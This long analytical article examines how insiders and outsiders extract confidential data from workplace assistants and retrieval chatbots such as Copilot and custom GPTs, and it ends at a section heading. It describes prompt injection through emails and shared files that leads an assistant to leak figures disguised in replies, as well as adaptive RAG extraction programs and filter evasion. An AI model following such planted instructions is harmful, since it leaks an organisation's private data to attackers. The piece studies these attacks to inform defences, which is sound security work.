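The group that makes more attempts may still do less damage, because a group's yearly harm is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average harm of a success. Insider-risk figures in Help Net Security's article show that the type of incident that costs more each time can cost less over a year. A careless insider incident costs an average of $747,107, and an organisation in the sample has 13.8 of them a year, for a total of about $10.3 million. Ponemon Institute found that credential theft costs more per incident, at $842,462, but with 5.3 incidents a year the total is about $4.5 million.

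In data breaches generally, insiders do only slightly more harm per case than other attackers. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) found that attacks by malicious insiders cost the most, averaging $4.92 million, compared with $4.91 million for supply-chain attacks and $4.8 million for phishing. With costs this close, which group does more damage overall would depend largely on how often each attacks. Extracting knowledge from AI assistants may be different, because one success can reveal anything from a colleague's salary to the weak points of a power grid.

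In the invented example with 17 exposed assistants, insiders and outsiders make about 500 attempts each. Insiders know what to ask for and can often tell whether an answer is right, so suppose 40% of their attempts succeed, against 10% of outsiders' attempts. That gives 200 successes by insiders and 51 by outsiders. If most insiders are only curious and do $1,000 of harm each, while outsiders publish or sell what they find and do $20,000 each, insiders cause $200,000 of harm in total and outsiders just over $1 million. But if one of the 200 insiders is a contractor who passes a grid's configuration to a saboteur, and the damage comes to $5 million, insiders do far more harm than outsiders, even though the number of attempts hasn't changed.

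## Employees and a shared workplace assistant

Many companies give all their office staff the same AI assistant. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, answers questions using a company's emails, chats and files. An employee who logs in with her own account is an insider authorized to use the assistant, but she can still get material her employer never meant her to read. This can happen if someone shared a file too widely, if the company trained a model on documents from several departments, or if the assistant searches with one person's permissions and passes the result to someone else.

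### Files shared too widely

Copilot shows an employee only what she already has permission to view, as John explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (2026). It searches with her permissions, unlike assistants that use maker credentials, the login of the person who built them. But many employees have permission to view far more than anyone intended. A team shares a site with the whole company for one project and forgets to undo it, or nobody reviews a group's membership for years. Microsoft calls this oversharing and counts it among the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

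The TikTok video is a comedy sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a restructuring plan marked not for sharing and suggests that she plan for her job ending in February. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, told John that he had seen many real cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it. He has a product to sell and gave no figures, but the mechanism is simple enough to make his claim believable.

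Brenda makes an ordinary request and has no idea that the plan exists, whereas the attacker in the grid paper has to manipulate the input to get past an instruction. So training the model to resist manipulation would not have helped Brenda's employer.

Bargury thinks companies used to rely on badly protected files being too much trouble for most curious people to find. Spending ten seconds on each of 50,000 files in a shared drive would take almost 140 hours. Keyword search was already much faster, but it works best for people who know what they are looking for. An assistant that searches by meaning can show the restructuring plan to someone who only asked about her goals.

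Whether this counts as extraction is debatable. The employer didn't want Brenda to read the plan, but the plan's access list allowed her to. Access control worked as configured, but it protects a company only as well as the company maintains its permissions.

Correcting them may mean reviewing thousands of sites. In the meantime, a company can turn on Restricted SharePoint Search, a Microsoft setting that limits Copilot and company-wide search to a chosen set of sites. This restores some of the old difficulty of finding files, but it also makes the assistant less useful. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey of security leaders in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. CoreView, which ran the survey, sells software for managing Microsoft 365 and benefits from that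 fear.

### Bob and the HR model

A company can correct the permissions on a file, but not on text that a model has already learned. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, gives the example of Bob, who works outside human resources (HR). His company fine-tunes a model on internal documents, including HR data such as pay policies. Bob can't open the HR documents, but if the company lets him use the model, he can ask it about pay.

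An assistant fine-tuned on a company's HR files may reveal a confidential policy to an employee, either word for word or in paraphrase. The employee might be trying to extract the policy, or might come across it while drafting an email. Either way, the employee never opens an HR file, so file-access logs would show nothing unusual. Companies accept this risk because fine-tuning can teach a model their specialist knowledge more thoroughly than retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does, and because shorter inputs make the model cheaper to run.

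Bhatt and colleagues argue that the usual defences don't work in Bob's case. A company can remove names and other personal details before training, but a pay policy may be confidential without containing any. A filter can search answers for patterns such as card numbers, but it can't detect whether an answer comes from a document the user isn't allowed to read.

They also consider differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one document can affect the finished model. Let *A*(*D*) be the model that comes from training on the documents *D*, and let *D*′ be the same collection with one document changed. For every set *S* of possible models, the method guarantees that

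Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

With a small ε, changing one document makes little difference to the result. But traces of a pay policy may appear in a hundred documents, and for a group of *k* documents the factor grows to exp(*k*ε). If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7 for one document and more than 10⁴³ for a hundred, which gives no protection. The company could make ε a hundred times smaller, but training would then need so much random noise that the model would learn little of use.

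Their own rule is much simpler: a user may use a fine-tuned model only if she may read every document in its training data. If *T* is the set of training documents and *R*(*u*) is the set that user *u* may read, then *u* may use the model only if

*T* ⊆ *R*(*u*)

The model can then repeat anything it learned in fine-tuning without harm, because everyone who can question it could have opened the original.

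### Three users and four documents

Suppose a company has three employees and four documents, with these permissions:

| Document | Alice, HR | Bob, engineering | Carol, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disciplinary guide | Yes | No | No |
| Repair manual | No | Yes | No |

If the company trains a model on all four documents, nobody may use it. Alice can't read the repair manual, and neither Bob nor Carol can read the disciplinary guide. The company has to choose a group of users and a set of documents that all of them may read:

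| Users | Training documents | Users × documents |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob and Carol | Handbook | 3 |
| Alice and Carol | Handbook, pay policy | 4 |
| Alice | Handbook, pay policy, disciplinary guide | 3 |
| Bob | Handbook, repair manual | 2 |

The company can't add a user or a document to any row without breaking the rule. It may always use less than a full row, for instance by training a model on the handbook for Alice and Bob alone.

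A model that serves everyone can draw only on the handbook. If the company denies Bob access, it can add the pay policy, and if it also denies Carol access, it can add the disciplinary guide. The trade-off is harsher in a real company, because the documents open to all staff are often the least informative about anyone's work.

Bhatt and colleagues treat the choice as a graph problem. They draw the users on one side and the documents on the other, with a line wherever a user may read a document. A permitted group is a *biclique*, in which every chosen user has a line to every chosen document, and its number of lines is the product in the table. Finding the biclique with the most lines is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case.

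They therefore use a shortcut. For each distinct access list, the program finds all the documents that everyone on the list may read. It then adds any other users who may read those documents too, discards groups that are too small, and keeps the group with the largest product. The example's four distinct access lists produce the four rows of the table, so the program would choose Alice and Carol. The shortcut should work well where a few access lists govern most of a company's documents, which the researchers say is common.

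But the product is a crude measure of usefulness. A model for 5,000 employees trained on 100 canteen notices scores 500,000, while one for 20 engineers trained on 10,000 design documents scores 200,000. The engineers' model is probably the one worth building. The researchers suggest giving important users or documents more weight, but leave this for later work.

Microsoft uses a version of the method in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own documents. The person making a model names the security groups that should have access. According to Microsoft's instructions, Copilot Tuning then leaves out any file those groups can't open and suggests other groups that would allow the model to be trained on more files. In the example, if the maker named Alice and Bob, the model would be trained only on the handbook, and the software might suggest Carol in place of Bob.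 itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a copy of a Microsoft notice, describes the product as a public preview that administrators can restrict to certain users or switch off.

The rule still depends on correct access lists. If someone shares the pay policy with the whole company by mistake, the program will include it in the model for everyone. Correcting the list won't remove the policy from the model, so the company would have to withdraw the model or retrain it. The same problem arises when a correct list changes. If Carol moves to another department and loses her right to see the pay policy, she must also lose access to the model that includes it.

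### An email that the assistant reads

A RAG system can check permissions at every search and still leak confidential information if it checks only those of the person asking. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to an email from Bob. The assistant searches her mailbox and files with her permissions, so it may include a figure that seems relevant but comes from a report Bob can't open.

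Bob can also cause this deliberately, through indirect prompt injection. He hides an instruction in his email, and when Alice asks for a reply, the model may follow it and look up something confidential. Alice can read the draft before sending it, but the model can disguise a revenue figure as a harmless detail such as a proposed meeting date, so she may approve it without noticing. If the assistant sends replies automatically, she can't check them first. The researchers describe a similar risk in shared documents, where one author hides an instruction and another asks the assistant to improve the text.

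Bob needs only Alice's email address, not a login to the assistant or access to her files, so he could be a colleague or an outsider. The search still runs with an insider's permissions, and every file it returns is one that Alice may read. The grid paper assumed that only people with legitimate access can send messages to an internal assistant and read its replies. By emailing Alice, Bob can do both without that access, and nobody has to misconfigure a public chatbot.

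In June 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed what they called the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim didn't have to click on anything. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more ways for an outsider's email to draw data out of Copilot. The recipient didn't need to open the email, because Copilot could retrieve it when the recipient asked a legitimate question (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft fixed all three flaws between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and Simonovich's employer, the security company Cato Networks, knew of no real attacks that had used them.

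The danger extends beyond email and Copilot. Using fictitious personal data, Yang, Na and Choi (2026) showed in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* that someone who controls only a web page can obtain a user's details from a chatbot that reads the page. All these findings show that outsiders can use this route, but they don't measure how many do.

As a remedy, Bhatt and colleagues propose participant-aware access control, which checks the permissions of everyone involved before any text reaches the model. In the example with four documents, a reply from Alice to Carol could draw on the handbook and the pay policy, but a reply to Bob could draw only on the handbook. If Alice copied Bob into her email to Carol, the reply could no longer use the pay policy. A stranger has no permission to read the company's files, so the assistant would have to answer him without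 them. If a reply needs material that someone involved isn't allowed to read, the assistant must ask Alice for consent or, if it sends replies by itself, leave the material out.

This principle is sound because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a malicious email. Alice's manager and a thief might ask for the same revenue figure in the same words, so the answer should depend on who is asking. But much ordinary correspondence tells people things from documents they can't open, as when a salesperson quotes a customer one price from an internal list. As a result, Alice might get so many requests for consent that she stops reading them.

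The check must also cover people Alice doesn't think of as participants. The *ReLeak* emails could affect Copilot's work while the recipient was asking about something else. To prevent this, the software would have to count the sender as a participant whenever his text is in the model's input, even if Alice isn't writing to him.

Administrators can now take the blunter measure of stopping Copilot from using external or untrusted emails as source material, as Asböck reports in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026). The setting was in preview in August 2026 and off by default. It should help against outsiders but probably not against a malicious colleague, and a sales team that answers customers all day may refuse to turn it on.

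### What ConfusedPilot found in 2024

Two years earlier, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) had already studied malicious employees in *ConfusedPilot*. They complained that vendors concentrated on attacks from outside the company and had published little about insiders. Their threat model assumes that employees trust Copilot's answers and that the company can't trust every employee. The attacker puts a document on a shared drive where colleagues and Copilot can read it, then waits for a colleague to ask Copilot about the subject.

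The ConfusedPilot attacker writes material that Copilot uses to answer someone else's question, whereas the grid paper's attacker writes the question. Most of the ConfusedPilot attacks therefore spread false information. In one, a saleswoman's fake report led Copilot to tell a director that sales were falling and to leave out the genuine report.

The main finding about confidential content was that Copilot could go on using text after it had been deleted, because it searched an index of the company's documents that it updated at intervals. In tests, Copilot still revealed a document's contents for about 164 seconds after the researchers deleted it. When they removed only the confidential text, the delay was about 183 seconds.

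They warn that an owner might share a confidential file by mistake and correct the error before anyone opens it, but after Copilot has indexed the contents. An employee could then get the text from Copilot without opening the file. Their evidence for this scenario is indirect, because they timed deletions, not withdrawn permissions. The employee would also have only three minutes to ask the right question. Oversharing can leave a file open for years and is surely the greater danger.

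These timings describe Copilot in 2024. Companies now have more ways to restrict it. Orchestry, a vendor, lists six that work on top of ordinary file permissions, including encryption by sensitivity label and data loss prevention rules. Microsoft also plans a control that would keep its Cowork assistant from using files and emails in its answers if software has classified them as sensitive, even if nobody has labelled them. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date. The control could exclude some of the files that people overshare because they never thought about them.

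Extra controls can fail too. John recounts that in February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged a coding error that had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, despite policies meant to block this. The emails were in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, so the error mostly showed people their own writing. The same kind of error in a shared folder could have done much more harm.

### Rules outside the model and filters that judge requests

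Access lists are rigid, and keeping them up to date takes a lot of work. Some researchers have therefore tried letting a language model decide whether a request suits the user's role. In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a model checks each question before the search and each answer before the user sees it. An administrator can describe a role in ordinary language and change the description at any time.

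The test used 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, with its character classes as the roles. A wizard could ask about a wizard's spells but not about a cleric's. Of 389 questions, the system should have blocked 261 and allowed 128. With the best of four models, it made the right decision 85% of the time, compared with 91% for a conventional filter that matched the user's role to labels on the documents.

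The researchers also give the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of blocked questions that deserved it, with recall *R*, the share of forbidden questions that the system blocked:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

ARBITER had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.91, for an F1 of 0.89. The conventional filter had an F1 of 0.93. Lorenzo and colleagues call the results close, but the gap in security is large. ARBITER let through roughly 24 of the 261 forbidden questions, or about 9%, while the conventional filter, with a recall of 0.98, let through about five. Both wrongly refused around a quarter of the legitimate questions, so ARBITER leaked more without being much more convenient.

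An employee can also try again. If she asked in ten different ways and each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, she would succeed at least once 61% of the time (1 − 0.91¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, but an employee who learns from each refusal could do better than that.

The conventional filter would probably perform better in a company than it did in this test. Some of its errors occurred because the model already knew the rules of Dungeons & Dragons, which are public, and answered from that knowledge after the filter had withheld the documents. A general-purpose model is unlikely to know a firm's unpublished pay policy.

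Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, trained models to take the user's role into account. They invented companies with 20 roles and tested the models on two datasets. The best models reached 90.0% accuracy on one dataset and 89.3% on the other, but they granted 19% and 25%, respectively, of the requests they should have refused. The 25% is an average of results that varied widely from run to run.

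These models refused almost every request from a role that didn't exist in the company, but only 81% and 75% of requests from a real role for another role's material. So they were much worse at stopping employees who overstep their permissions than at stopping obvious outsiders, whom a login would stop anyway. In a separate test, Almheiri and colleagues tried requests that included false claims of authority or commands to ignore the policy. One model resisted 70% of them on average, and 87% after training on similar examples.

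Safeguards with error rates like these can't be a company's only protection for salaries or a grid configuration. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in large companies, more sensibly requires a search to check whether the user may see a document as well as whether it is relevant. It also asks companies to record each search, who made it, which documents it returned and why the software allowed or refused access. Such records would help companies notice extraction by insiders, which often goes undetected.

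Filters are still useful as a second layer. An access list usually covers a whole file, but the minutes of a meeting may contain ten harmless paragraphs and one about redundancies, which a filter might catch. It might also catch a pay file whose permissions mistakenly let everyone read it. The filter should screen only material that has already passed the permission check, so that its mistakes don't expose files the check would have blocked.

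### People who may read the data

Permission checks don't stop employees from misusing data they are entitled to read. For example, a payroll clerk might plan to sell her company's salary list. She may open every document used to fine-tune the HR model, so the rule for fine-tuned models lets her use it. A search limited to files she may see still returns the list, and a role-aware filter allows payroll questions because they fit her job. This isn't strictly knowledge extraction, because she is allowed to have the data, but the salary list still leaks.

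The payroll clerk could have copied the salary list without an assistant, although one might save her time by collecting figures from several files. *AGL-1* suggests that software should also consider the business purpose of a request. This may discourage casual curiosity, but a thief can give a false purpose. Limits on volume are more promising, since a clerk who normally looks up one person at a time has little reason to request 3,000 salaries in an afternoon. However, she could avoid such a limit by spreading her questions over several months, so that each day's questions looked like ordinary payroll work.

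## Chatbots that search private documents: what it helps an attacker to know

Suppose a stranger gets into the chatbot a payroll clerk uses, which searches the company's documents with RAG and has no permission checks. Both can only type questions and read replies, but only the clerk knows beforehand what the salary list is called, who is on it and what a believable salary looks like.

That knowledge matters because each answer draws on only a few passages, often three to twenty. To copy the whole store, an attacker needs questions that together reach every part of it, and replies that repeat the passages instead of summarising them. An attacker who wants one document needs only a question that finds it.

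### Coverage

In *Connect the Dots*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure an attack by its coverage, the share of the store that the search has retrieved at least once. If *D* is the store and *D*ₖ(*q*) is the set of *k* passages retrieved for question *q*, coverage after *B* questions is

Coverage = |*D*ₖ(*q*₁) ∪ *D*ₖ(*q*₂) ∪ … ∪ *D*ₖ(*q*_B)| / |*D*|

A passage counts once, however often it comes up.

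Suppose a chatbot searches a store of 1,000 passages and retrieves five per question. If every passage were equally likely to come up, each would have a 99.5% chance of being missed by one question and a 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being missed by 200. An attacker who asked 200 questions could therefore expect to retrieve about 63% of the store. An outsider who can think of questions about only a tenth of the subject would keep retrieving from the same 100 passages, so he could never cover more than 10% of the store.

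| Questions asked | Coverage, questions on the whole subject | Coverage, questions on one tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 9% |
| 200 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 92% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10% |

These numbers measure the advantage of an insider who knows the names of the company's departments, products and projects. An employee who knows only her own department's work may also get no further than 10%.

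Real systems retrieve documents unevenly, because some passages resemble many different questions while others match almost nothing people ask. When Yao and colleagues put 1,000 questions to a store of 1,000 biomedical documents, retrieving five each time, they covered only about 28% of the store. Evenly random retrieval would have covered 99%. Retrieving 20 documents per question raised coverage above 60%. A developer who increases the number of documents retrieved to improve the answers therefore also makes the store easier to copy.

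Coverage also overstates how much is stolen, because the model may not repeat every passage it receives. Suppose each question retrieves a random 0.5% of the store, and each retrieved passage has an independent 40% chance of appearing in full in the reply. After 200 questions, the attacker can expect to have 1 − (1 − 0.4 × 0.005)²⁰⁰, or 33%, of the store. After 500 questions the figure is 63%, the same as after 200 questions if the model repeated every passage. A defence that makes the model summarise most of the time may therefore only slow the attacker down, unless the model summarises the same passages every time.

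Coverage, the share of the store an attacker extracts, is a poor measure of the risk to a single document. One passage out of 1,000 is only 0.1% of the store, but it may be the only one worth stealing. If each question returned five passages at random, an outsider would need 139 questions for an even chance of retrieving it, while an employee who knows the document's title might need only one.

### How programs replaced the missing knowledge

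Early attacks on RAG systems used fixed lists of questions, so an attacker who guessed the subject wrongly got very little. *RAG-Thief* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, November 2024) describes a program that uses each stolen passage to find the next. Its first message combines a question on any subject with an instruction to repeat the retrieved text. When a passage comes back, a small language model writes several guesses at the text before and after it. These guesses tend to resemble the real neighbouring passages, so the program searches with them and queues any new text it finds to repeat the process.

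The researchers tried this on three stores of 100 passages each: patient-doctor conversations, emails from the energy company Enron, and the first five chapters of a Harry Potter novel. The program sent 200 queries, and the search retrieved three passages for each. On average across the three stores and three models, the program recovered 59% of the passages without knowing the subject and 63% when it knew the subject. The same knowledge raised the recovery rate of an older attack with fixed questions from 14% to 23%, and from about 9% to 32% on the novel alone. Knowing the subject therefore helped a great deal when the questions were fixed but added little when a program could adapt them.

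These stores were tiny, though. The program also did best on the novel, where one passage leads to the next and the story may have been in the language model's training data. Jiang and colleagues also recovered 71% to 89% of the text from test chatbots they had built on two commercial platforms, OpenAI's GPTs and ByteDance's Coze. But when Yao and colleagues ran RAG-Thief against stores of 1,000 separate documents, it covered an average of 9.6% in 1,000 queries, and nothing when the chatbot used GPT-4o-mini.

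A month after RAG-Thief, Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, in *Pirates of the RAG*, released a method that suits unconnected documents better. It starts from one common word and builds up a list of topics, each with a score. A small language model, which can run on a home computer, writes a query around three of the topics, choosing those with high scores more often. The program then extracts new topics from whatever passages come back. A topic that keeps producing passages the attacker already has loses points:

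new score = max(0, old score − penalty)

The penalty is between 0 and 1 and is larger for topics closely related to the repeated passages. Each new topic starts with the highest score currently on the list, and the attack stops when every score reaches zero. In effect, the program collects the vocabulary that an employee would learn at work.

Di Maio and colleagues tested the attack on three stores of 1,000 passages. They counted a passage as recovered if the stolen wording was close enough to the original.

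| Store | Covered after 300 attempts | Recovered after 300 attempts | Attempts until the attack stopped | Recovered by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and doctor conversations | 56.3% | 56.2% | 4,305 | 95.8% |
| Encyclopedia articles | 34.5% | 20.1% | 9,805 | 78.8% |
| Biomedical research | 32.9% | 27.4% | 8,155 | 88.8% |

An outsider who began with a single word could therefore take most of a store, but knowing so little made the attack slow. Each attempt could involve several messages, and preparation alone took 11 to 15 seconds per query, or roughly 16 to 35 hours per store. With a limit of 50 attempts a day, the biomedical theft would have taken more than five months. The researchers point out that such limits delay a patient attacker but don't stop him.

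### What an insider still knows better

Yao and colleagues built a newer program, RAGCrawler, which maps the things the chatbot has mentioned and how they are related, then looks for gaps. If a support chatbot has described the fixes for two faults but not for a third, the program asks about the third. It never tells the model to copy its documents, so its questions look like a customer's. With 1,000 questions and ten documents retrieved for each, its coverage of the document stores averaged 66.8% across four stores and four models.

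They also tested how much knowing the topic in advance helped. One attacker received a short description of the store's topic, while the other worked it out from the reply to one harmless question. Average coverage across four stores was 69.0% with the description and 65.5% without it.

But an employee knows much more than a general topic. She may know a project's code name, a customer's account number or the date of a meeting. None of these experiments gave the attacker anything so specific, and they measured the theft of whole collections, where specific knowledge helps least.

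An insider is also better at telling whether an answer came from the private documents. A chatbot mixes facts from those documents with things the model learned in training, and sometimes with invented details. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, found a method that can substitute for this inside knowledge. They put the same question to the chatbot and to an ordinary model with no access to the documents, then compared the replies sentence by sentence. Sentences unlike anything in the ordinary model's reply probably came from the documents.

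The classifier found 91% to 96% of the private sentences when the attacker knew the store's subject, and 77% to 88% when the store covered many subjects and the attacker knew none of them. The two settings used different data, so some of the gap may come from the more varied store rather than the attacker's ignorance. The method can't show whether a document is out of date or an unapproved draft, which a colleague would often know.

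*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, November 2026) also assumes an attacker who knows neither the subject nor the size of the store. Its program writes queries without a language model, by swapping words in passages it has already stolen until the text differs enough in meaning to retrieve something new. Within a fixed number of queries, it recovered up to 96.9% of a store. Software now makes up for most of what an outsider doesn't know when copying a collection in bulk. An insider still has an advantage when she wants one particular document without asking hundreds of questions.

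### The 2026 benchmark

Results like these are hard to compare because each team chose its own stores, models and measures. Qi, Sahu and colleagues ran six attacks against four defences under the same conditions in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (February 2026). Their main stores held medical conversations, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and facts about Pokémon. They added Chinese and Vietnamese medical data to check that the results weren't specific to English.

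Three of the attacks use more or less random queries, made of random sentences, random tokens, or tokens chosen to match random points in the search engine's embedding space. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text's meaning, and the search engine retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The other three adapt their queries to what they have already found. DGEA aims each query at a point far from everything it has already retrieved. CopyBreak is a later version of RAG-Thief. IKEA uses natural questions about likely topics and, unlike the other five, never instructs the model to repeat its documents.

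For the retrieval stage, Qi and colleagues divide the number of different target passages retrieved by the total number retrieved, repeats included. This measures an attack's efficiency, which is different from its coverage, the share of the store it retrieves. In the earlier example, 200 questions retrieve 1,000 passages from a store of 1,000, and about 633 of them are different, so both measures are 63%. If the store held 100,000 passages, retrieving the same 633 would still give an efficiency of 63%, but coverage would be only 0.6%.

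| Attack | New passages as a share of all retrieved, no defence | The same, with a similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random embeddings | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |

DGEA was the most efficient attack when the chatbot had no defenses, but it worked well only if the attacker used the same embedding model as the chatbot. Its results fell sharply otherwise. A contractor who helped build the system would know which model it uses, but a website visitor usually wouldn't. CopyBreak and IKEA did about as well with a different embedding model because their queries are in natural language.

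The similarity threshold in the last column is a defence at the retrieval stage. It makes the search drop any passage that isn't close enough in meaning to the query, even if nothing better is available. This weakens attacks whose queries are semi-nonsense but does little against CopyBreak. IKEA's score rose, but that doesn't mean it stole more, because the researchers divide by a total that the threshold also shrinks.

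Another defence uses a language model to reject, before retrieval, any query it judges to be an attempt to extract documents. This blocked most attacks that openly asked for a copy but was ineffective against IKEA.

The remaining two defences work while the model writes its reply. One is an instruction not to reveal raw or private information, and the other is an instruction to summarise only as much as the answer requires. Summarising reduced copying by very different amounts. For the random-token attack, the overlap in wording between replies and retrieved passages fell from 100% to 4% on the Vietnamese data, but only from 61% to 36% on the Chinese. IKEA's overlap was at most 2% even with no defence, because it uses ordinary questions, which the model answers in its own words. The attacker learns facts without getting the documents, which is enough for someone who wants to know a colleague's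 salary but a poor result for someone copying a database.

### What ordinary users lose

With a similarity threshold of 0.5 or more, nearly every attack in the benchmark retrieved almost nothing. But as Qi and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, the search also missed many more of the passages that legitimate questions needed. A new employee who doesn't yet know the company's terms would probably be affected most, because her questions are the vaguest. Summaries also have a drawback, since a lawyer may need a clause word for word.

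The benchmark also covers SAGE, a more drastic defence in which a language model rewrites the entire store in advance to remove the original wording. On the two stores small enough to test, it reduced copying more than the other defences that act on the text of replies. The replies still scored an average of 53.1 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the retrieved text. The researchers estimate that rewriting 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. A large company could afford that once, but its emails change every day, and staff could no longer use the chatbot to check exactly what somebody wrote.

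Screening doesn't reliably stop the newest attacks. Coşğun and colleagues tested their attack on five chatbots that screened both queries and replies. It was the most successful attack on four of them, with recovery rates of 50.7% to 96.3%.

### When the questioner is allowed to be there

Most of these defences look for odd behaviour, but an employee can get what she wants by asking natural questions about topics the documents cover, as the IKEA attack does. A filter that checks the intent behind queries will flag few of hers. The one that Yao and colleagues tested flagged only 1.07% of RAGCrawler's queries. A similarity threshold favours her because she knows the right terms, so her queries closely match the documents. If she wants a single fact, such as one salary, a summary of the retrieved documents may well include it.

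*RAG-CT* (2026) proposes blocking queries that match one record much better than the rest, because attacks on someone's personal data tend to do this, while ordinary questions tend to match several related records about equally. This cut the success rate of two attacks with fixed questions from above 0.8 to zero, and that of RAG-Thief and Pirates of the RAG to below 0.1. The defence could work well for a public health chatbot, whose visitors have no legitimate need for any single patient's record, but in a hospital it could block nurses, who look up single patients all day.

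Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, look for copying instead. Their software adds meaningless random strings to the retrieved passages as markers. A normal answer shouldn't contain them, so the software stops the reply if one appears. An attacker might tell the model to leave the markers out, so the software also runs the query with an added instruction to print them. If they're missing from that second reply, something in the query is probably suppressing them. This is a clever way to catch bulk copying, but an employee who asks for a fact and gets it in new wording shouldn't set it off.

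Xie and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate use and leakage often can't be told apart by their content, because the difference lies in the user's intent, and that no single exchange reliably shows an attempt at extraction. They also advise against putting highly confidential material, such as a trade-secret algorithm, into any RAG system. This advice is stricter than the grid paper's, which concerns only public chatbots.

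Unlike the attacker, an operator can calculate coverage exactly, because it knows how large the store is and can log which passages the search retrieved for each user. In the example with 1,000 passages, someone whose questions ranged evenly over the whole store would pass 10% coverage after about 22 questions, while someone who asked only about her own tenth never would. Unlike a daily limit, a running total would catch the clerk who spreads her questions over several months. Yao and colleagues similarly argue that defences should examine a user's whole sequence of questions, because each one may look harmless alone.

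Interpreting the total would take judgement, since a long-serving employee may cover half the store in the course of honest work. The total would also miss the theft of a single document, which adds only 0.1%. It works only if the operator knows who is asking. On a public chatbot with no login, an attacker can reset the total to zero by opening a new session.

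## Private files inside public custom GPTs

Custom GPTs show what can happen when people ignore the grid paper's advice to keep sensitive data out of public chatbots. In November 2023, OpenAI began letting paying users build their own versions of ChatGPT without writing code. A builder wrote instructions, uploaded up to 20 files for the GPT to consult and could then publish it. The files, which OpenAI calls "knowledge", work like the document store of a RAG system. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* says that visitors must sign in before they can chat, but signing in only proves that they have a ChatGPT account.

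Users found within days that they could download the files uploaded to custom GPTs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) describes a GPT from the salary website Levels.fyi, which drew graphs from a spreadsheet of pay at technology companies. Anyone who asked for the spreadsheet could download it. A few days later, OpenAI added a warning for builders that conversations might include file contents and that users could download files if the builder had turned on Code Interpreter, a tool that lets ChatGPT write and run programs.

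### Five ways out

In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied how an outsider could get these files. Their attacker has an ordinary account and can inspect whatever OpenAI's servers send to his browser. They left insiders, such as a platform employee who steals files for profit, to later work.

They used metadata, the descriptive data behind each GPT's page in OpenAI's store, for 651,022 GPTs as of 17 July 2024. Of these, 154,870, or 23.79%, had knowledge files, with an average of four each. The researchers then interacted with 1,466 GPTs, about two-thirds of them the most used in the store and the rest chosen at random. They found five routes by which information about the files, or the files themselves, got out:

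| Route | What an outsider could get | Did it depend on the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Store metadata | Number and types of files | No |
| Start of a conversation | Titles, types and sizes | No |
| Document search | Titles and, for many files, the full text | No |
| Code-running tool | The original files | Yes |
| The model's reply | Titles and contents, sometimes invented | Yes |

The store metadata, the start of a conversation and the document search leaked information because OpenAI's servers sent the browser more than the page needed to show. At the start of a conversation and during document search, a blank message returned the same file data as a request for the files. Training the model to refuse suspicious requests would not have prevented the leaks, because none of them required such a request. Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, had already noticed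 that the servers would return details missing from a GPT's page, including a field for attached files.

The experiments with longer system prompts suggested that hiding part of a model's output can make extraction harder, but this works only if the hidden part stays on the server. In the GPTs tested, the document search sent the full text of 55.3% of the files to the browser. It seemed to take a GPT's smallest files first and stop at a total of about 100,000 tokens, so a two-page list of salaries was more exposed than a long manual.

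The model's own replies were the least reliable source. When Shen and colleagues compared the file titles in these replies with the titles the servers had sent, the replies were 84.2% accurate for GPTs with the code tool and 65.4% for those without it. Some GPTs listed only some of their files, and others made files up. These errors cast some doubt on earlier studies, which usually counted an attack as successful if the GPT produced a file's name or contents. In one of those studies, Su and colleagues reported success with 41.2% of 1,000 GPTs.

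### The missing permission check

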